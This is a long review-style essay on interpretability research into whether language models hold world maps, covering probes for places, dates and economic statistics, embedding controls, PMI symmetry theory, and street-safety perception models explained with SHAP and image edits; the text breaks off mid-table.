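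They also found that some neurons, units in the model that each compute a single activation, had values that followed latitude, longitude or dates fairly closely without any probe. They call these space neurons and time neurons. One had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. This is better evidence than the probes provide, because nobody had trained the neuron to predict dates. The researchers could also change the model's prediction of the decade in which a work was written by fixing the neuron's value, an early example of editing such representations.

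They concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". But earlier researchers had recovered the rough positions of a few hundred cities from static word embeddings, so part of the map may require only word co-occurrence. A later reanalysis of the place data tested that possibility.

### Economic statistics

Coordinates are a convenient test because everyone agrees on them, but we learn little about a society from them. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England tried the method on economic statistics for 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 companies listed in the US. The regional figures were for 2019 and the company figures for 2022.

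They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and took the continuation as the model's written answer. For the probe, they saved the activations for the last word of the sentence, mostly from layer 25 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and fitted a ridge regression on them. They always tested the probe on counties in states left out of its training data, because otherwise it could have done well by learning each state's average. The results below are rank correlations with the official figures.

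| Statistic | Covers | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person | US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people | German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |
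| Total assets | US companies | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Share price relative to book value | US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model's written answers were at least as accurate as the probe's predictions for often-quoted statistics, and usually much less accurate for obscure ones. The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, which suggests that it was recalling published figures. For other statistics, it tended to repeat the same few numbers. The probe's predictions were spread out like the real figures but did not match them exactly.

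The comparison behind the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", somewhat favors the probe. In the main test, the probe was trained on the correct figures for about 80% of the counties, while the model answered with no examples. Buckmann and colleagues partly address this by training probes on smaller samples. With only 25 correct figures, the probe beat the written answers for most statistics, by an average of 0.05 in rank correlation. They also tried giving the model five examples before the question, but on average its answers were worse than with the unfinished sentence.

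In another test, they used no correct figures for the target statistic. They trained a small neural network on the correct figures for all the other statistics and on the model's own written answers for the target. Its estimates were almost always better than those written answers, by 0.07 on average. When trained without the written answers, the network usually did worse than they did. It needed at least rough figures for the target statistic, so the activations don't seem to have one part that holds the requested figure whatever the statistic.

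The researchers also tested whether longer reasoning helps a model retrieve the information. They compared Qwen 2.5 with QwQ, a version trained to reason before answering. QwQ used a median of 1,767 words and word pieces per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. Its reasoning about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, covered the national average, the local economy and the effects of Hurricane Sandy. QwQ did better on the three county statistics for which Qwen 2.5 was least accurate, but not consistently on the others. For most statistics, a probe on Qwen 2.5 was more accurate than either model's answers. Current reasoning models are much stronger than QwQ and might do better.

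Central banks could use a model's activations to fill gaps in data. Buckmann and colleagues hid between 10% and 50% of the values for some statistics and estimated them with three standard methods. They then repeated this with 25 extra numbers for each place or company, which summarised the model's activations for its name and the year. The extra numbers reduced the errors in all five datasets, by an average of 14% for the US counties. They also trained a probe on state figures and used it to estimate county figures. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the model's written answers, though for population they were worse than random guessing.

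Such an estimate can help a statistician fill gaps in a table, but it is poor evidence of what happened in a particular county. The probe may only be detecting that a county is rural, southern and poor, and predicting the level of overdue mortgages found in similar counties. It would then be accurate for typical counties but miss those where borrowers had an unusually good or bad year, which are probably the counties that most interest social scientists.

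It is also hard to tell how much the model had learned about mortgages. Even if the activations contained only a county's region, wealth and population density, the probe could have learned how these relate to overdue payments from the correct figures it was trained on. But for the regional data, probes worked better when the sentence named the statistic than when it gave only the place and year, so the activations probably also contained something specific to the statistic. For companies, naming the statistic made little difference.

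### Features that cluster on the map

A probe finds only what a researcher trains it to find, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for features they haven't chosen beforehand. They need something like it because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A model seems to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over several neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties.

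An autoencoder is a small neural network trained to reproduce its input. This one converts the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, sets all but the largest to zero, and uses the remaining numbers to reconstruct the activations. Because only some of the numbers can be used for any input, training encourages each one to stand for something that recurs in the data. Researchers treat each number as a possible feature and look at which inputs give it a high value. In one model, for example, a feature had high values for text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

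In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) used this method to look for features that cluster on the map. They gave Mistral 7B, a small language model, the names of 6,294 places in the UK, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. They averaged the model's activations over each name and checked whether nearby places had similar values.

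They measured clustering with Moran's I, a standard statistic in geography:

I = (n / W) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of places, xᵢ is the value of a neuron or feature at place i, and x̄ is the average value across places. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and W is the sum of the weights. A pair of neighbours adds to the total if their values are both above average or both below it, and subtracts from the total if one is above and the other below.

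Suppose four villages lie along a road, and only adjacent villages count as neighbours. Moran's I is 0.33 if a feature's values along the road are 1, 1, 0, 0, and −1 if they are 1, 0, 1, 0. With thousands of places and no spatial pattern, it would be close to zero.

Of the 12,288 neurons De Sabbata and colleagues examined across three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a Moran's I of at least 0.3 and a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. Many of these responded to several separate areas. One had very high values in New York State and Northern Ireland, and values that rose steadily from northern to southern Italy.

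The sparse autoencoder turned the 4,096 activations at the middle layer into 32,768 possible features. Some of these were easier to interpret than the neurons. One had high values in southern Italy and low values elsewhere, and another had high values for large cities, including New York, London and Milan. A third had high values in both north-eastern Italy and north-western England, for no obvious reason.

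Only 67 features, or 0.2%, were clustered. A simple explanation is that few features were active at all. More than 99.5% had a value of zero for every place, and 67 is a large share of the roughly 150 that remained. The autoencoder had more possible features than there were place names to learn from, so most could be expected to go unused. The study suggests a more complicated explanation, that the model may store geographical information sparsely and diffusely. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say that the decomposition needs more work.

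A bigger problem is that place names can cluster without the model having learned where anything is. De Sabbata and colleagues added the country, province or state to each name, because Italy alone has 77 places called San Lorenzo. Every place in Wales came with the word "Wales", so a neuron that responded to that word would produce a perfect cluster. They expected this and looked for patterns that crossed the boundaries of the areas they had named. A cluster of places across southern Italy is one example, since the prompts named only provinces.

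The names cause a similar problem, which is harder to remove. People who live near each other usually share a language and name places in it. Many Welsh place names begin with "Llan", and many villages in the parts of England where Danes settled have names ending in "by" or "thorpe". A neuron that responded to "Llan" would have high values across much of Wales even in a model that had never read a sentence about Wales. One neuron in the study had particularly high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands and lower ones in the big cities. This could reflect something about rural England or something about how villages there got their names.

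The study's null hypothesis was that a model's activations for neighbouring places are unrelated, and similar spelling among neighbouring names could be enough to reject it. A stricter test would compare Moran's I for the features with Moran's I for the letter sequences in the names, to see whether the features cluster more. Researchers could also test places whose names suggest a different location, such as Liverpool in New York State, Verona in New Jersey, and Trelew, which has a Welsh name but is in Argentina. Trelew should have a low value on a feature that represents Wales as a place and a high value on one that represents Welsh spelling.

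### From a place name to a burglary rate

Probes have the same problem. Suppose a probe could predict the murder rates of unseen towns in Germany and Brazil from the model's activations for their names. The activations would have to contain something related to murder rates, but this might only be that "São" is a Portuguese word. If the towns with Portuguese names in the probe's training data had higher murder rates, the probe could learn to predict higher rates for Portuguese names. Testing it on unseen towns would not reveal this, because the unseen towns in Brazil would have Portuguese names too.

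A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers a question, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. In Buckmann and colleagues' figures on burglary in EU regions, the probe's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the official rates, while the model's written answers had a correlation of −0.43. The model tended to give higher burglary rates for regions where the official rates were lower, even though a simple formula could extract a roughly correct ranking from its activations.

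The official figures may be part of the reason. Police in richer parts of Europe tend to record more burglaries, partly because more victims report them, whereas people often associate crime with poverty. The model's written answers may have reflected regions' reputations, while the probe was trained to predict police records. If Buckmann and colleagues had instead trained the probe on a survey of how safe residents feel at night, it might have produced a third ranking from the same activations.

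## What it shows that a map can be decoded from a model

Researchers disagree about what it means that a probe can find a town's location in a model, even though location is a simpler matter than the number of burglaries. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only an enormous collection of superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They took the coordinates they decoded from Llama 2 as evidence for the second possibility.

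A sceptic can explain the same coordinates by which words tend to appear together. Texts about Lyon and Marseille share French surnames, prices in euros and mentions of Paris, while texts about Osaka and Kobe share a different vocabulary. If a model gives similar activations to names that appear with similar words, places in the same region will end up close together, and a probe can turn that closeness into a map. Both explanations predict a high R², so we can't use a high R² to tell which is right.

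Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, gave the sceptics some early support. They predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities from three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and from word2vec's fixed vectors. Word2vec did about as well as the language models, and the average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres. But the models were much smaller than later ones, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that their size explained the poor results.

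### The same probe on fixed word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's Llama 2 experiment with the same 39,585 places, type of probe, and split between training and test places, but replaced the model's activations with static word embeddings. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText, three widely used sets of vectors, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 in the original experiment with Llama 2.

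An average of word vectors describes a place poorly. The average for "Salt Lake City", for example, mixes the general meanings of "salt", "lake" and "city". Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. This gives Georgia the country and Georgia the American state different vectors. About 89% of the places have such a vector, and the table compares the methods on test places that do.

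| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R² and come fairly close to Llama 2, but their typical error in kilometres is much larger. Half of Llama 2's predictions were within 758 km of the right place, about the distance from London to Zurich. For the article vectors, the median error was 2,448 km, about the distance from London to Moscow. Pythia's median error was also less than half that of the article vectors, despite the similar R². Because R² depends on squared errors, this suggests that Pythia placed most towns fairly well and a few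 extremely badly.

The article vectors also had two advantages. Each is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to infer from the name which place is meant, and they come from Wikipedia, which also supplied the list of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations between words can hold this much geography, and does not claim that language models lack a model of the world.

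It also doesn't cover causal evidence, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that fixing the value of one neuron changed the decade Llama 2 predicted for a work. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) decoded the positions of objects from a model's vectors, then changed those vectors to test whether the model uses them. They concluded that language models have linear models of space. A static embedding can't serve as a control for experiments like these because it produces no answers to change.

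To find out what information a probe on static vectors might use, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with longitude or latitude. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names further west were closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". "Dengue" and "mozambican" were closer to southern places. For some words, this similarity had a correlation of up to 0.45 with a coordinate, although none of the words specifies a coordinate. The probe's estimates of how far east a place is may therefore rely partly on the tendency of writers outside the Americas to use British spelling.

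### Countries, towns and continents

Barenholtz also tested how accurately a place's coordinates can be predicted from its country alone. A predictor that gave each place the average position of its country's training places had an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama 2 probe.

To test for detail within countries, the study subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. A probe that put Lille one degree north of the French average and Marseille one degree south would get credit for the order, even though both cities are actually further from the average. Llama 2's correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language model's advantage is mostly in getting the country right, which richer word associations could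 also achieve.

Llama 2's activations probably contain more local detail than these correlations suggest. Barenholtz also removed everything a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained of the activations. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe may have missed local detail because differences between countries made up nearly all the error it was trained to reduce. When Barenholtz also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so a linear formula could not recover most of this local detail from the word averages.

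Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States, which Barenholtz did not re-examine, support the same conclusion. Their probe on US places reached an R² of 0.80 with the same Llama 2 model, and all of that variation is within one country. Knowing only the state might explain much of it, but when they left out one state at a time, the average error rose only from 0.14 to 0.19, still far below the 0.5 of random guessing.

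Models' written answers also suggest that they rely on larger regions, such as states and countries, to judge where cities are. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for the direction from one city to another. Memphis, for example, lies west of Milwaukee, although Tennessee is mostly east of Wisconsin. On questions like this, where the states or countries suggest the wrong answer, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama 2 7%. On the other questions, all three scored above 85%. People, who do have mental maps, make the same kind of mistake, so these errors don't show that the models lack one. Newer models may do better.

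For the hardest test, Barenholtz trained a probe on four continents, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this for each continent. With every set of vectors, the probe did worse than always guessing the average. Llama 2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89. With the Americas left out, Llama 2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, enough to put Chicago in central Asia.

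This is a severe test, because a probe trained without the Americas had almost no training examples that far west. A similar test on dates gave a slightly better result for the language models. Barenholtz divided 37,539 historical figures into five periods by year of death and left out each period in turn. Llama 2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero. This is weak evidence that the language models had learned something about time that the static vectors lacked.

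### Why word counts put the months in a circle

Barenholtz shows that word associations can support a map, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation of why. They start with how often two words appear near each other, compared with how often they would if they were unrelated. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

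PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

P(i) is word i's share of the text, and P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If "ski" and "December" each make up one word in 1,000, they should form one pair in a million by chance. If they form four in a million, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that appear together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

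Programs such as word2vec choose vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the results gives roughly the words' PMI. (The proofs use a close substitute for PMI that always lies between −2 and 2. For "ski" and "December" it would be 1.2.) So anyone with the table of PMIs can work out how the vectors are arranged.

The theory's main assumption is that the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same PMI as June and July. Karkada and colleagues found that this describes the English Wikipedia well. An invented example with four seasons shows what follows from it. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce all of those values:

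| Season | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Summer | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

For instance, spring and summer give 0.71 × 0.71 + 0 + 0 = 0.5, and spring and autumn give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The first number is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. Plotting the other two numbers puts the seasons on a circle in the right order. Over the year, the second number follows a cosine wave and the third a sine wave.

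Waves appear because of the regularity of the table. Let c(d) be the PMI of two months that are d months apart, and let the months have the values of a wave, cos(2πj/12) for month j. Multiplying the table of PMIs by these values gives, for month j,

Σ c(d) cos(2π(j + d)/12) = λ cos(2πj/12), where λ = Σ c(d) cos(2πd/12)

Both sums run over all 12 distances around the year. The sine terms cancel because the month d places before has the same PMI as the month d places after. The result is the original wave multiplied by λ. Patterns that a table only rescales like this are called its eigenvectors, and these eigenvectors supply the main components of the word vectors. The matching sine wave has the same λ, so the two waves have equal height and together trace a circle.

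Faster waves, which go up and down several times a year, are also eigenvectors. Their λ is smaller because PMI falls off smoothly with distance, so they only add ripples to the circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma 2 when the word appeared alone, but moved back towards the circle when the prompt made clear that it meant the month.

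### From waves to coordinates

Years don't repeat in a cycle as months do, so the theory predicts that their vectors form an open curve instead of a circle. The slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other, and faster waves add bends. The vectors for years in Wikipedia followed this pattern closely, with kinks around the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of articles about the wars, which make those years unlike others the same distance apart.

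Places vary in two directions, and the slowest waves are gradual changes across the map. The researchers built a theoretical table in which the PMI of two US states depends only on the distance between them. Its main patterns resembled those in word embeddings and in Gemma 2, but the researchers compared the maps by eye. They also left out Gemma 2's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-part names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The strongest pattern in a set of place vectors may therefore be unrelated to location.

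A linear probe can recover a coordinate from these waves because adding enough of them together makes a straight line. For any position x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

At x = 0.5, one wave gives 0.64, three give 0.42 and five give 0.55. The vectors already contain the waves, so the probe only has to learn how much of each to add. Karkada and colleagues prove that a few slow waves are enough for a rough answer and that more waves improve it. Halving their limit on the squared error takes about twice as many components for years on a timeline, but four times as many for places on a map.

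This may help explain why the probes failed on missing continents. Weights that combine waves into a straight line across Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania need not continue that line across the Americas. A probe could therefore fail there even if the model had arranged the whole world sensibly, so the test is better evidence about the probe than about the model.

The assumption that only distance matters is a strict version of what geographers call the first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant ones. Hecht and Moxley, in *Terabytes of tobler*, credit this law with much of what makes spatial data special. For cities, the strict version is doubtful. *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles* (2018) fitted a "gravity model", in which the number of articles that mention both of two cities falls with the distance between them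 raised to a power. The best-fitting power was only 0.17, so doubling the distance reduces joint mentions by about 11%, compared with a 75% reduction in force under Newton's law of gravity. The study left out pairs of cities that never appeared together, which probably makes distance look less important than it is.

Distance has a clearer effect on whether two cities are mentioned with the same other cities. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) measured this similarity on Wikipedia and found that it had a very high correlation with distance, though the study averaged many pairs before plotting them, which hides a lot of scatter. The two results are compatible. Once fame is accounted for, a newspaper may mention Lyon with New York nearly as often as with a small town nearby, even if Lyon and the town are mentioned with many more of the same other places than Lyon and New York are.

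### The months without each other

Shared associations also explain the most surprising result in the paper. Karkada and colleagues erased the direct evidence about how months relate to each other, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The abstract describes this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but the researchers kept the sentences and set the PMI of every pair of months to zero, as if the months were unrelated. Deleting the sentences would be a somewhat harsher test, because it would also remove the other seasonal words in them.

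The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August". December and January therefore have similar patterns of association even if they never appear together. The table covers 25,000 words, and pairs of months account for only 144 of its 625 million entries. The main components depend on all the seasonal words together, so changing those entries has little effect on them.

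The researchers confirmed this with a much smaller table. The 12 months and just ten highly seasonal words were enough to reconstruct the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. Place names should work similarly. A model could learn that two towns are close without reading a sentence that mentions both, as long as the towns share a river, a dialect or a football league.

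Vectors don't always preserve such a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The months formed a circle when the network had little space and had to use the links between words. With more space, the network could give each month its own direction, and the circle disappeared. The arrangement in a model therefore depends on both the text and how much the model has to compress it.

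### What would count as a model of the world

Barenholtz and Karkada et al. both trace much of the map to text statistics. Barenholtz treats word associations as a rival explanation that any claim about world models has to beat, whereas Karkada et al. treat them as the way facts about the world enter a model. For example, "ski" appears near "December" because December is a good month for skiing in the countries that produce most English text. Karkada et al. even suggest that models trained only on text develop a form of perceptual grounding, since the models' vectors for colours resemble a colour wheel.

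The two accounts also suggest different results at borders. Malmö is much closer to Copenhagen than Aarhus is, but Malmö is in Sweden and Aarhus is in Denmark. Copenhagen's vector should be more similar to Malmö's if distance alone determines the vectors, and to Aarhus's if country matters most. Barenholtz's results suggest that country matters more, but neither study tested pairs like this. Liétard and colleagues found that word2vec's vectors for cities in the same country had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries. But cities in the same country also tend to be closer together, so this difference doesn't show whether country or distance matters more.

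A model can also learn a map without relying on co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether one American city lies north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than any other. A probe could still predict the coordinates of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. The network had learned coordinates because the task required them. Language models may learn some of their maps this way too, since text contains many statements about distances and directions. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches the co-occurrence statistics, because one that doesn't was probably learned for a task.

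Being able to decode coordinates is also weak evidence of how a model arranges places overall. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. One model calculated distances, another angles, another compass directions, and so on. The models never saw any coordinates, but a probe could recover them in most cases. Yet the arrangements were very different. Training on distances produced something like threads, training on angles a sheet, and training on compass directions separate clusters. As Park puts it, "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". Models trained on two or three kinds of question developed more similar arrangements, even when they shared no kind of question.

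Park then tested whether a model trained on all seven kinds of question would use a single map for all of them. Its main components looked like a map of the world even without a probe. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the model further on questions about them. A person who knew the distances from a new city to enough others could mark it in an atlas and work out the angles too. But after learning about the new cities through distance questions, the model could answer only distance questions about them. Learning about them through angle questions did help with the other tasks. So a model can have an excellent decodable map and still fail to use it as people use an atlas.

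### From a map to a society

Geography affects text because people mostly trade, marry, govern and play football with others who live nearby, and then write about it. A researcher who can decode a map from a model can reasonably infer that nearby places have similar associations in the training text, and that this partly reflects shared languages, institutions and contact. The map itself adds nothing to an atlas. Errors are more informative, such as the kinks around the world wars in a decoded timeline, but researchers can spot them only because they already know the correct answer from an atlas or a calendar.

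Decoding can also provide information about how often the training text mentions something. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could convert a model's activations for the first item into those for the second. How well the formula worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the two items appeared together in the training text. In OLMo, it worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average. They could then roughly estimate how often a term occurred in a corpus, even for a model not used to fit the estimate.

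That study covered only facts and left out associations such as the one between "pilot" and men, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". A country's reputation for safety is the same kind of association, and a decoded safety ranking is less trustworthy than a decoded map for several reasons.

Locations can be checked against an atlas, but no comparable reference exists for safety, so a researcher can't tell whether an odd result about safety comes from the text or from the measure chosen to check it. The text is also more likely to contain shared mistakes about safety. Few people have a reason to put Recife in the wrong place, and their mistakes are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so more text will average them out. Mistakes about safety often are in the same direction, because travel writers repeat each other's warnings and film-makers set thrillers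 in cities already famous for crime, and adding more text won't correct for that.

A probe that can only tell Brazilian towns from German ones could also look accurate. Suppose three German towns have 0, 1 and 2 murders per 100,000 people and three Brazilian towns have 15, 20 and 25. A probe that predicted 1 for every German town and 20 for every Brazilian one would have an R² of 0.91, even though it couldn't distinguish between towns in the same country. Barenholtz's tests would help here too. Before claiming that a model contains information about safety, a researcher should compare the probe with one that knows only the country, and then check whether it ranks towns correctly within Germany and within Brazil.

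Even if a probe succeeded within countries, the cause would be unclear. The months' vectors form a circle because many words vary with the time of year, which exists independently of what people write about it. But the words near a city's name might vary with its crime rate, its poverty, its popularity with film-makers or all three. Under Karkada and colleagues' mathematics, any of these would produce a direction that a probe could read.

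The experiment with the months also suggests that such an association would be hard to remove, because text can imply it without stating it. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors could identify a story's emotion from a list of 12 with 41 to 51% accuracy, against 8% for random guessing, even though the writer of the stories was told never to name the emotion. Similarly, words such as "gang", "armoured" and "kidnapping" could convey Brazil's reputation, so a model might still associate Brazil with danger after its developer had deleted every sentence that calls the country dangerous.

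## Testing which features drive an answer by changing them

The words near a city's name may vary with its crime rate, its poverty and its popularity with film-makers. A researcher can find out which of these affects a model's answer by changing the signs of one and leaving the others alone. If the answer changes when only the signs of poverty have changed, those signs affected it. A correlation between poverty and the answer isn't enough to show this, because poverty may only accompany the real cause.

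Much of this research uses photographs of streets, because it is far easier to remove graffiti from a picture than to remove poverty from everything people have written about Brazil. Suppose a model rates how safe streets look and gives low ratings to those with graffiti. Researchers could make three claims about graffiti, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Graffiti lowers the model's score | Remove graffiti from photographs and score them again |
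| Graffiti makes people feel less safe | Show people the same street with or without graffiti, chosen at random |
| Graffiti leads to more crime | Clean a random selection of real streets and compare later crime there with crime in the others |

Passing one test doesn't imply passing the next. A model could give a street a lower score for murals that residents like, and residents could feel safer on a clean street even if robberies are just as common there.

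### How a model learns what looks safe

The best-known training data for such models come from Place Pulse, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Volunteers on its website saw two street photographs side by side and chose the one that looked safer. The safety part of its second version contains 502,357 choices about 84,899 images, according to *Modeling Perceived Street Safety from Street View Imagery* by Mendoza, Satera and Vergara.

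Researchers then have to turn these choices into scores. The share of comparisons that an image won is a poor measure by itself, because some images face tougher opponents than others. Mendoza and colleagues therefore use

q = (10/3) × (W + average W of the images it beat − average L of the images it lost to + 1)

where W is the share of its comparisons that an image won and L is the share it lost. Suppose an image won 60% of its comparisons, the images it beat won 40% of theirs, and the images that beat it lost 30% of theirs. Its score is (10/3) × (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 1), or about 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A neural network can then learn to predict the scores from the pixels.

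Other researchers train the network on the choices directly. *Modeling and Explaining Perceived Fear of Crime from Street View Imagery* (2025) describes a network that gives each image a score f and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people choose image 1) = eˢ / (1 + eˢ), where s = f(image 1) − f(image 2)

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people choose the first image, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. In this study, 65 people made 171,942 choices about photographs of a district of Seoul and the city of Anyang, and the network predicted 82% of the choices kept back for testing. But the researchers set aside pairs of photographs rather than individual photographs, so most of the test photographs had probably also appeared in training.

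### Dividing the credit among trees, roads and walls

*Modeling and explaining perceived walkability in urban environments using street view images* (2025) used the same type of network, called RSS-Swin, with 171,118 paired choices about how walkable streets look. The researchers wanted to explain the scores as well as predict them, so they used another model to label the objects in each image, measured the image's brightness, and estimated each feature's contribution with a method called SHAP.

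SHAP comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide winnings fairly among players who cooperated. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one street and the average prediction. For feature i, the method goes through every set S of the other features and measures how much the prediction changes when i joins the set:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

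M is the total number of features, and |S| is the number of features in the set S. In a common version of SHAP, f(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their real values and the others take values from randomly chosen streets. The fraction makes the formula an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Correlated features can make the result misleading. Suppose half of a city's streets are rich and tree-lined, and the other half are poor and treeless. People rate the rich streets 6 and the poor ones 4, and don't care about trees. If we code trees and income each as 1 or 0, at least three formulas fit these ratings perfectly.

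| Formula | SHAP value of trees on a rich street | SHAP value of income on a rich street |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 2 × trees | +1 | 0 |
| 4 + 2 × income | 0 | +1 |
| 4 + trees + income | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The SHAP values are correct for all three formulas, but only the formula based on income describes how people rate the streets. A researcher can't tell from the data which formula that is, because the data include no poor streets with trees. A planner who relied on the first row would plant trees on poor streets without improving the ratings. If a researcher measures only what is visible in the photographs, the features won't include income, and the researcher may attribute its effect to trees.

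Editing a photograph of a poor street to add trees would supply the missing case, and scoring it again would show whether the model uses trees. Edits are therefore better suited than SHAP to answering Janowicz's question about what would have to change in a street to raise its rating.

The Seoul study shows another gap, because the researchers applied SHAP to a simpler model rather than to the network that had learned from people's choices. They fitted the simpler model to the network's scores, using the share of each picture taken up by each of 25 kinds of object. It accounted for 80% of the variation in those scores, so it is a fairly good imitation of the network, which itself imitates the choices of 65 people.

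In that model, the amount of visible road mattered most, followed by pavements, trees, buildings and cars. Predicted fear was lower where more road was visible and higher where there was more wall or bare earth. Plants, grass and fences were associated with less fear in the 10% of areas with the lowest predicted fear, but with more fear in the 10% with the highest. The researchers looked at the photographs and found that "fence" included barred windows and the edges of building sites, and that the plants in the high-fear areas often grew on vacant lots or up old façades. A planner can't tell from such results how a new hedge would affect fear.

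### Editing one thing in a photograph

Tang and Law ran a direct test in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026), using 50 street scenes, ten each from Amsterdam, Abuja, San Francisco, Santiago and Singapore. For each scene, an AI model proposed five small changes from a fixed list, such as removing graffiti from a particular wall or repainting a faded crosswalk. An image generator then made each change separately to the original photograph, with up to five attempts.

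The generator could easily change something else, such as the light or the shape of a building, so GPT-5.4 checked every result. It checked that the picture still showed the same place and looked realistic, that the change was confined to the intended spot, and that the change was recognisably the one requested. Of the 250 proposed edits, 177 passed. All 73 rejected edits failed the last check. In 45 of them, GPT-5.4 found no change at the target, and in 25 the generator had altered other parts of the picture. In Santiago, for instance, it added a new crosswalk in the foreground instead of repainting the existing one. Repairs to street lighting were especially difficult, and only 30% passed.

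Tang and Law scored each accepted picture with a model trained on Place Pulse and subtracted the score of its original. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means safer.

| Edit | Accepted edits | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer shop windows | 2 | +0.96 | 0.18 to 1.73 |
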